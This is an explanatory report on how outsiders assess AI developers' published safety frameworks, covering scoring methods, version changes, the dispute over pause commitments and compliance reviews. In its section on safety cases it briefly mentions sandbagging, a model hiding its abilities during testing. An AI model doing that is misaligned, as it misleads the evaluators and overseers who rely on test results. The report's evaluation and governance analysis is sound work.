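# Third-party assessment of AI developers' safety frameworks, and the capacity it requires

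## What a safety framework is and what can be assessed

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe harms its most capable systems might cause, how it will test for them, which test results will oblige it to act, and what it will then do. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes all of them as risk management policies for keeping the risks of advanced AI at an acceptable level. No common standard defines "acceptable" and each developer sets its own level, which is a large part of why outsiders want to check the frameworks.

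Safety frameworks mostly address catastrophic harms. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, though they concede that it is somewhat arbitrary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. A minority also cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents frameworks as an addition to a company's ordinary risk management, unusual in that they prepare for abilities that no AI system has yet.

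### One commitment, from threat to decision

Frameworks usually have four parts, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The example below follows a single commitment through all four to show how they connect. The commitment and its numbers are invented, but it resembles thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for biological weapons.

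The first step is risk identification, in which the developer works out how its systems could lead to disaster. This is hard. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists what a developer would ideally know about weapons production, including which steps AI can make easier, for which weapons and which people, and by how much. Suppose the imaginary developer settles on one path to harm (a "threat model"), in which a person with an undergraduate science degree uses its chatbot to produce and release a known pathogen.

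In the risk analysis, the developer states its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It might decide that its model must add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack of this kind that kills more than 1,000 people. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the developer chooses a stand-in it can measure with a model evaluation, a test of what one AI model can do or tends to do. In this example, it recruits volunteers with basic science training, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compares how many complete a harmless substitute for the laboratory work. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards, at a doubling of the volunteers' success rate.

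Risk treatment covers the safeguards. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must filter its inputs and outputs, train it to refuse such requests, and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Stelling and colleagues ask for a measurable target here too, so that each danger threshold has a matching protection threshold. The imaginary developer promises that its safeguards will stop 95% of attempts to misuse the model, and that it will hold the model back until they do.

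Governance determines who makes that decision. A named risk officer reads the results and can block the release, the board receives a report, and an independent reviewer checks the work. If the safeguards stop only 80% of attempts, the officer blocks the release.

A little arithmetic shows whether these pieces fit. Suppose that the yearly chance of such an attack without AI help is 1 in 10,000, that the number of attackers stays the same, and that the volunteers' gains carry over to real attackers. A model that multiplies success by *u* then adds this much risk each year:

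added risk = 1/10,000 × (*u* − 1) × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

If a model triples success and 5% of attempts get through, the added risk is 1 in 100,000, which equals the developer's stated tolerance. The 95% target is therefore sufficient for any model that multiplies success by up to three. A model that multiplies success by 1.9 falls below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to add safeguards, but the model adds a risk of 9 in 100,000, nine times the tolerance. The developer could thus keep every commitment in the framework and still run far more risk than it said it would accept. To stay within its tolerance, it would have to set the threshold at 1.1.

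Real frameworks seldom include the numbers needed for this sum. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, no developer reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Other links can also be missing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve included safeguards on deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. An assessor (a person or body outside the developer that judges its framework, its conduct or its evidence) therefore has to establish which links exist before judging their strength.

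### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit that month, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later.

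The deadline seems to have mattered. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of these documents with its date, and seven of the twelve developers published their first version between 3 and 17 February 2025 (xAI's was a draft). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that six other signatories still had no framework in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

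In September 2026, Zhu still counted twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Several important developers are not among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, records no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. An assessor can examine these companies' models and conduct, but has no public framework to assess.

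Developers' safety frameworks kept changing even though the number of developers stayed the same. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its ninth numbered version. Developers have also begun to split their commitments across several documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate governance or compliance framework beside the main policy, and the European Union and California both impose duties on such documents. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the main policy into its compliance document, and that its announcement of the revision did not mention the move. Someone who reads only the best-known document could conclude that the company had dropped them. Assessors therefore need to collect every document in force and record the version and date of each.

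### Why testing a model does not assess a framework

A model evaluation assesses one model at one time, while a safety framework is a set of promises about many possible results, most of which have not happened. A model can pass every test under a framework that would have allowed its release even if it had failed.

xAI is a case in point. The Future of Life Institute reported that no procedure at xAI connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, which left the thresholds with no practical force. A good result from an xAI model would be news about that model. It would tell nobody what the company does with a bad result.

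Meta's April 2026 revision also shows this. Under the earlier text, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Under the new one, it may deploy such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk. The same test score can now lead to a different decision, and testing alone would not have revealed the change.

The pass mark itself may also be poor. In its framework of December 2025, xAI set as its acceptance criterion a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a benchmark called MASK. A model that was dishonest 49 times out of 100 would have passed. (xAI replaced the number with a qualitative criterion in June 2026.)

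A framework can work as intended even when a test result is bad, as when a model crosses a capability threshold and the developer then holds it back until the safeguards work.

### Three questions an assessor can ask

Alaga and colleagues group their grading criteria under three questions: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it, whether the company will adhere to it, and whether third parties can give assurance of both. An assessor can ask the first two almost unchanged. Some developers now publish risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how much risk their current models pose. Anthropic has set itself a schedule of one every three to six months. The third question is therefore more useful when narrowed to whether the evidence in such a report supports its conclusion.

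| Question | Documents and access | What a "yes" leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework adequate? (adequacy review) | All current framework documents; the threat models, risk tolerance and reasoning behind each threshold | That the developer follows it; that it covers threats nobody has yet thought of |
| Does the developer follow it? (compliance review) | Dated test records, minutes of release decisions, safeguard and security logs, interviews with staff | That the commitments were strong enough; that the developer will keep them next time |
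| Does the evidence support the developer's risk claim? | The full risk report, raw results and test methods; ideally the model and its safeguards, to repeat key tests | That the claim holds for later models; that the developer would act on a worse result |

An adequacy review is the easiest assessment to begin because it can start from public text, but its results are easy to overrate. Stelling and colleagues say they score whether commitments are present, not how good they are, so even a high score from them would not show that a framework is adequate. Matching the best current practice would not show this either. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone had formally verified its safety, in which case the whole industry could follow best practice and still fall short. An assessor also needed the developer's estimate of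 the risk without AI to find the fault in the invented commitment above, and companies may well keep such estimates private.

Karnofsky wants critics to be more lenient about thin reasoning. He compares early frameworks to a minimum viable product, which a company releases to find its faults, and suggests looking instead at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. This was sensible advice in December 2024, but it seems weaker now that two jurisdictions use the frameworks to hold companies to account, because a regulator who relies on a threshold has to know whether it is sound. Assessors could still add his test to their own, since it takes little effort.

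A compliance review requires access to internal company information. For the invented commitment, the assessor would ask for the dates of the volunteer trial and the release, the result of the safeguard test, and the risk officer's signed decision. The significance of a finding of compliance then depends on how the commitment is worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and a company can comply with "may consider" by doing nothing. Alaga and colleagues also want the assessor to consider future compliance, including how hard the commitments are to meet and whether the people in charge of them have real authority. Records of past conduct provide only part of the evidence for this.

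The question of evidence is the most technical. A developer may make its claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three usual arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Suppose the imaginary developer argues that its model lacks the ability. In its trial, 12 of the 40 volunteers with the model succeeded, against 10 of the 40 without it, a ratio of 1.2, which is below the threshold of 2. But with so few people, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.5, so the trial cannot rule out that the model more than doubles the success rate. The trial therefore does not establish the developer's claim, even though the developer followed its framework and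 reported its result honestly. An assessor would also want to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the model might have hidden them, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

### Who uses the answers

According to Alaga and colleagues, a regulator needs evidence of compliance if the law requires a company to implement a specific framework, and a judgement of adequacy if the law requires the company to keep risk acceptable by whatever means. In either case, the regulator needs findings tied to a particular version and date.

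Stelling and colleagues note that business customers who build an AI model into their own products take on some of its operational and legal risk. These customers need to know whether the developer's claims hold for the model they are buying, with the safeguards they will get, and to be told when the model or the safeguards change. Most of them have little use for a verdict on the developer's policy as a whole.

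It is less clear whether insurers would use framework assessments. Stelling and colleagues name regulators, investors, deployers and civil society as users, but not insurers. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices, lists the AI Underwriting Company among its author affiliations. To set a price, an insurer would presumably want estimates of the likelihood and size of losses, along with a record of past incidents, so a simple finding of "compliant" would not help much.

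Members of the public mostly cannot check technical claims themselves. Alaga and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which a company makes its framework sound better than it is. Lay readers benefit most from a short statement of which question the assessor answered, who paid for the assessment, and what the assessor did not get to see.

Governments in other countries may need the most detail, because many of them cannot repeat the assessment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries and rates most of them as having fairly well-prepared institutions but being weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. It calls for evidence that other countries can compare, interpret and review. An authority that uses a foreign assessment in its own decision, a practice known as reliance, has to see the method, the access the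 assessor had and the limits of the finding. It also has to know whether the model sold in its country, in its languages, is the one the assessor examined.

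## Scoring the text of a published framework

Three groups have developed ways to score a framework's published text. Alaga and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a grading rubric. Stelling and colleagues, working for the French risk-management non-profit SaferAI, later scored all twelve published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks as part of its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index*. Each method omits something that another includes, so the procedure below draws on all three.

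### The procedure

The assessor first saves a dated copy of every document in force, to record which version is being scored. Scores go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the same month the Institute's index appeared. Assessors can also easily score the wrong version. The Institute's evidence sheet dates xAI's framework to August 2025, although xAI had replaced that version in December, so xAI's grade seems to be based on a superseded text.

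The next step is to choose criteria. Stelling and colleagues took theirs from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, and they describe the result as an aspirational benchmark that nobody in the industry yet meets. An assessor could instead ask only for what the best developers already promise, which would produce higher scores but a weaker test. The choice of criteria also depends on what a framework is for. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while most others concentrate on catastrophic risks. NVIDIA scored 16% and Cohere 8% in SaferAI's study, presumably partly because of this difference in aim. A different aim doesn't excuse every omission, however. Cohere said it left out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them immature, and an assessor can judge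 whether that reason is good enough.

Each criterion needs a checklist so that two people reading the same passage look for the same things. A developer could meet SaferAI's criterion on qualitative risk tolerance by stating its tolerance in money for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons, or by describing a scenario.

The assessor then sets the weights, and should do so before scoring anything, since otherwise it is tempting to adjust them until the ranking looks right. Weights usually come in layers, and this can hide how much depends on a single judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from the index's July 2025 round, makes the layers visible. Risk identification carries 25% of the total. Within it, known risks carry 40%, unknown risks 20% and risk modelling 40%. Anthropic scored 30%, 0% and 41% on these, so its score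 for risk identification was

0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41 = 28%

Each criterion's weight in the total score is the product of the weights at each layer. How well a developer covers the known risks counts for 5% of the total (25% × 40% × 50%), while the expertise of outsiders who search for unknown risks counts for about 0.5%. The list of criteria alone does not show this tenfold difference.

Every score should have a quotation from the framework beside it. Stelling and colleagues use seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A developer that never mentions the subject gets 0, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50. The marks are closer together near the ends because whether a commitment exists matters more than whether it is middling or slightly better. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may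 consider". Anthropic scored 100% on how often it tests its models because it named both a time interval and an increase in computing that would trigger new tests. Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less.

A second person then checks the scores. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the process was repeated until few disagreements remained. This is a serious check, but the published account does not include how often the scorers disagreed at first. It would be better if the second scorer marked a sample without seeing the first scorer's numbers, and the assessor published how often the two agreed before any discussion.

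The developer should get a chance to reply to draft scores before publication. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey in April 2026, and five answered. The survey let them add facts, but neither group describes a stage at which companies could comment on draft scores. A short comment period would be worthwhile because a developer will quickly point out that the assessor missed a passage or used an old version. The assessor should correct these errors and print any remaining disagreement next to the score, but give no credit for promises that are not yet in the text.

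Last, the assessor publishes the reasoning. Stelling and colleagues read a little over 100 pages of frameworks and published more than 100,000 words of explanation, with a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each score, so a reader can dispute any of SaferAI's scores line by line. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and a selection of reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C in its index came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a split between Bs and Ds.

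### Three methods

Alaga and colleagues grade a framework on seven criteria. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, and robustness is whether it allows for uncertainty. Feasibility is how hard the commitments are to meet, compliance is how likely the company is to meet them, and empowerment is whether the people in charge have the authority they need. The other two are transparency and external scrutiny. Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. Under credibility, for instance, graders look for reasoning that connects the threat models, thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk.

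Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work. Only an A or B also means that the effort matches the stakes, while a C means that it falls just short. Two graders who read a text the same way could therefore give it different grades because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The rubric's designers suggest three ways to apply it. In a survey, outside researchers grade the framework separately. In a Delphi study, they also meet to explain their grades to one another and can then revise them. In an audit, a third party grades the framework using confidential documents and interviews with key staff as well. Surveys and Delphi studies should be enough to grade transparency and much of credibility. They are poorly suited to grading compliance or empowerment, because a framework can describe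 an independent risk officer whom everyone at the company ignores.

The rubric remains little more than a proposal. The paper introducing it illustrates it with five imaginary frameworks and lists six weaknesses in the rubric. Three of these are that the criteria contain no sample commitments for a company to copy, that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, and that all seven criteria count equally although they are unlikely to be equally important.

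SaferAI's study addresses most of these complaints by being far more detailed. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, tying each score to specific practices. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a developer would get by adopting the best commitment any company had made on each criterion.

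| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

(The study's abstract gives the ceiling as 51%. The four dimensions count equally, and the figures above average to 54%. The executive summary has 28% instead of 39% for risk analysis, which brings the average down to 51%. OpenAI's own score in that dimension, the highest of any company, was 28%, so someone probably copied the best company's score where the ceiling should have been.)

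The gap between median and ceiling is more informative than the overall ranking. In governance, good practices exist and few companies promise them: G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk that earned 90%, while the median for that criterion is zero. In risk analysis, even the best commitments are weak. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could fix the governance gap by copying one another, but that nobody may yet have invented the methods they need for risk analysis. Sixteen of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability. Those companies may have something to teach the leaders, or they may find ambitious promises cheap because nobody expects them to build a model that would test them. (SaferAI also contributed to the writing of G42's framework, which came third.)

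The index has 37 indicators in six domains, but only four of them concern frameworks. The Future of Life Institute gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, and the experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew about, choosing their own weights. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so the framework grade makes up one sixth of the overall grade. Readers can therefore learn little about Anthropic's framework, which received a B-, from the company's overall C+.

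Even the domain grade reflects more than a framework's text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has one, because reviewers gave some credit for dedicated safety teams and for signing general commitments. xAI, which has published a framework, received a D, one step higher.

| | Alaga and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
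|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 7, with 21 indicators | 65, in 4 dimensions | 4 framework indicators out of 37 |
| Scale | A to F for each criterion | 0 to 100%, in seven steps | A to F for each domain |
| Weights | None | Fixed and published | Each reviewer's own |
| Scorers | Outside researchers or auditors | 4 researchers | Panel of 7 experts |
| Versions scored | None; imaginary examples only | Include Anthropic 2.2, Google DeepMind 3.0, xAI August 2025 | Anthropic 3.2 and its compliance framework, OpenAI 2, Google DeepMind 3.1, Meta 1.1 and 2, xAI August 2025 |
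| Best use | Structuring an expert panel or audit | Finding specific gaps and tracking them | A broad comparison for the public |

### Why the index and SaferAI do not confirm each other

Five companies appear in both studies and have a published framework. SaferAI ranks them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The index's framework grades give the same order, except that Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta. Two random orderings of five companies would match this closely only about 4% of the time, so the studies might seem to support each other.

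The Future of Life Institute's index is not independent of SaferAI's ratings, however. Its four framework indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute says openly that it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, leaving only the grading to its own reviewers. The overlap goes back at least to July 2025, when the institute's sheet on risk identification had the same three headings that SaferAI uses. *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (Semafor, 2025) nonetheless presented the two organisations' reports from that month as similar findings, without mentioning the overlap.

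If SaferAI's criteria omit something important, or its staff overlooked a passage, the index's reviewers may well have inherited the error. Different people who read similar evidence under the same headings put companies in a similar order, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the tastes of a few SaferAI researchers. But this is only weak evidence that the ranking is right. The evidence would be stronger if a group that chose its own criteria and collected its own quotations reached a similar ranking.

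The levels of the scores are also hard to reconcile, since Anthropic's 34% looks like a failure and its B- looks respectable. The two scores cover different versions of the framework, but their scales differ more, so one score shouldn't be converted into the other.

### An invented example

Suppose an assessor scores three imaginary developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, on four criteria. The last column contains the highest score on each criterion.

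| Criterion | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 10 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Capability thresholds | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safeguards | 75 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Governance | 90 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **50** | **43.75** | **40** | **72.5** |
| **Total, weights of 40, 30, 15 and 15%** | **36.25** | **40** | **50.25** | **69.75** |

With equal weights, Alder's total is 0.25 × (10 + 25 + 75 + 90) = 50. Alder comes first, Birch second and Cedar third. The median is 43.75 and the best-of-peers ceiling is 72.5.

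Suppose a second assessor thinks good governance is worth little in a company that has never said how much risk is too much. She gives risk tolerance 40% of the weight, thresholds 30%, and safeguards and governance 15% each. Alder's total becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.15 × 75 + 0.15 × 90 = 36.25, and the ranking reverses completely. The median falls to 40 and the ceiling to 69.75. Only the weights have changed, and both sets are defensible.

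Real rankings can be just as fragile. In SaferAI's results, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point because it is well ahead on governance, though behind on risk identification and risk analysis. Moving five percentage points of weight from governance to risk analysis would erase that lead. But OpenAI scored higher than Meta in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. An assessor can try different weights in a few minutes and should report which rankings stay the same.

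The ceiling also needs careful interpretation. It combines the best scores of different companies, so adding companies to the comparison can raise it but never lower it, and a single overgenerous score can raise it too. In the example, a developer that reached the ceiling would still score only 50 for its capability thresholds.

### Comparing two versions

To compare two versions of a framework, the assessor lines up the old and new texts one commitment at a time and marks each as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved to another document or removed. The assessor then scores both versions with the same criteria and weights, and notes any reason the company gave for each change.

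Much of the work consists of checking how firmly and specifically each commitment is worded. In February 2025, xAI's draft said that the company would have outsiders test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at AI research progress of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and it named three internal councils with a role in governance. Version 3.0 refers instead to unspecified "historical rates" and replaces the councils with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. They add that neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned something or had only weakened its commitments.

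A change can also have both merits and drawbacks. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* observed that an earlier rewrite of Anthropic's policy replaced specific safeguards for one of its higher danger levels with something closer to a promise to make a case for safety later. The post accepts this as reasonable, because exact safeguards are hard to settle in advance, but argues that such a policy does little to constrain the company.

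### The dispute over pausing

This complaint became much louder in 2026. Under its older policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained a promise to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of its reviewers' comments, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. The policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and in version 3.4.

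Anthropic calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and says it also adds published roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and risk reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The policy now provides for external review of those reports.

The fullest defence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite. The post mainly argues that Anthropic had never bound itself in the way many people believed, because it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Version 2.2 did contain a clause of this kind, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the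 mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. It also says that some of the old requirements seemed to be distorting the company's safety work.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. One of the index's reviewers went further, saying that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the retreat.

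Both sides seem partly right. Anthropic did reserve the power to change its policy, and a careful assessor would have marked the old promise down for it. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 only 50% for its commitment to halt development, the same as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and no company scored higher. But a company that reserves the right to withdraw a promise can still mislead people about how likely it is to do so, and the post is more or less an admission that this happened. Assessors should therefore score the revision clause together with the promise, because a pause commitment that a company can cancel as soon as it becomes expensive is worth much less than the same words in a policy that requires notice or outside consent.

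There is also disagreement about whether a single developer should promise to pause at all. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues reply, in effect, that tying standards to competitors can weaken safeguards across the industry, since each company that relaxes its own lowers the standard for the rest. The index's reviewers make the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have all also weakened their pause commitments. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown or pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that each would join only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and that no company has offered to go first. The leaders have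 also not specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

Stelling and colleagues did credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasoning alongside the change, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs.

None of this would change the overall score much. If the commitment to halt development carried an average weight, it would make up 1/65 of SaferAI's total, and a fall from 50% to zero would lower Anthropic's score by 0.8 of a percentage point. New commitments elsewhere in version 3.0 could easily offset that. The index's reviewers strongly criticised the retreat but still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of any company. An assessor who reports only totals would have missed the change that people in the field argued about most. Assessors should report commitments this important separately, whatever their weight in the total.

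### Testing the method

Google DeepMind ranked behind Meta in SaferAI's July 2025 scoring, although it had scored twice as high as Meta the previous October. According to Semafor, DeepMind objected that the scores did not take all of its safety efforts into account.

This is true, and SaferAI does it on purpose. Stelling and colleagues exclude research papers and model cards (documents that companies publish about individual models). They argue that these describe what a company did once, while a framework commits it to continue, and that counting everything would favour companies that publish a lot. Anthropic, for example, described an open-ended search for unknown dangers in a 2022 paper, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether it continues. The reply is convincing, but a low score shows only that the framework is thin, which DeepMind's objection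 doesn't dispute. It doesn't show that the company is careless. The index, which considers a wider range of evidence, puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta overall.

The objection applies more strongly to the comparison over time. SaferAI's first round, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, but the later study covers only frameworks. A company with a large body of research and a brief framework would score lower because of the change in scope alone. This may partly explain why DeepMind fell behind Meta, but readers of the news coverage would not have known that the scope had changed.

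Scoring text may also reward length. Amazon received the highest mark for protecting its models from theft, 74%, with a framework that spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards the company uses. Anthropic and OpenAI received 40%. The scale is designed to favour detail, with "substantial detail" required for a score of 75%. Detail deserves credit when it makes a promise easier to check, but three pages about a cloud company's existing security may reveal little about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model. Short text can also do well, as xAI earned praise for the industry's leading example of a published risk model, which consists of five concrete steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. To test for a bias towards length, an assessor could cut a framework to half its length without removing any commitment and see whether a fresh scorer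 gives it a lower score.

Scores also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. One such disagreement, on a criterion of average weight, would move a total by about 0.4 of a percentage point. Random disagreements across 65 criteria would mostly cancel out, but a scorer's consistent tendency to mark high or low would not. At SaferAI, one researcher made the initial scores for governance and another made those for the other three dimensions. Governance has by far the highest ceiling, and a more generous marker could account for part of that. The reviewers checked for consistency between companies, which would not necessarily have caught a difference between dimensions. The medians don't suggest a large effect, since governance at 20% is in line with the rest, but having both researchers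 score a few criteria from every dimension would have shown whether one marked more generously.

SaferAI acknowledges that even a perfect reading of the text would measure only written promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) likewise describes the implementation of frameworks as mixed. Scoring the text can also underrate a company that is more careful in private than it is willing to write down. The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty, and says it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little.

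According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to commit to less in writing, and their lawyers will prefer "may" where a scorer would reward "will". If scores fall over the next few years, scorers will not be able to tell from the text alone whether the cause is worse practice or better legal advice.

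## Checking whether a developer follows its framework

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) find almost no practical guidance on how to carry out a compliance review. They divide the task into six choices: who does the review, what information they see, how they measure compliance, what the company publishes, what happens if the company has fallen short, and when reviews take place. They write mainly for companies that volunteer for a review, so they weigh each option partly by its cost to the company. A regulator or customer relying on the result may well weigh the options differently.

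The case for using outsiders rests largely on experience in other industries. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have kept from senior management.

### The six choices

No type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have reviewed compliance in many industries and handle secrets for banks and defence clients, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have no record of compliance reviews. Security auditors understand technical systems better than governance, while specialist AI auditors mostly work on downstream applications and have weaker security themselves. Consultancies know risk management but seldom offer structured compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviews and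 internal investigations. Attorney-client privilege can protect what they find, which may help staff speak freely but can also keep the findings from the public.

Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combinations of assessors, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts work to an evaluation firm. These arrangements need more complicated contracts and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. Having one lead firm sign the findings would help.

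The choice of information matters at least as much. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents, internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish. Technical sources include raw test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests. If a company has promised to monitor its AI agents, board minutes could show that someone approved the monitoring, and a ticket could show that an engineer installed it. A walkthrough could show that staff respond to its alerts, and a log could show that it was running on a given day. More detailed sources give stronger evidence but expose more secrets, so the reviewer needs stricter security.

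A reviewer can measure compliance by grading the company against each commitment as written, by translating the commitments into specific controls and testing those, or by rating how mature the company's processes are. Grading against the original wording takes the least work and is easiest for outsiders to follow, but it leaves the most room for interpretation.

After a review, the company can publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned follow-up. Confidentiality can make staff and managers more cooperative. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, keeps its review results confidential, although a power plant may say that it was reviewed. Publishing a detailed report gives the company the strongest reason both to fix problems and to redact them. If the company publishes only a summary, the reviewer should write it.

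A company that isn't following its framework can carry on, or it can delay certain actions, such as a release or a training run, until it complies either in key areas or in every area. Letting it carry on gives it little reason to improve, while requiring compliance in every area could delay a release over a trivial lapse and encourage rushed fixes. Homewood and colleagues would let the company decide which findings it agrees with before any delay applies. This looks like a serious weakness, because a company would rarely agree with a finding that stops an important release. The company and the assessor should decide before the review who will settle disagreements.

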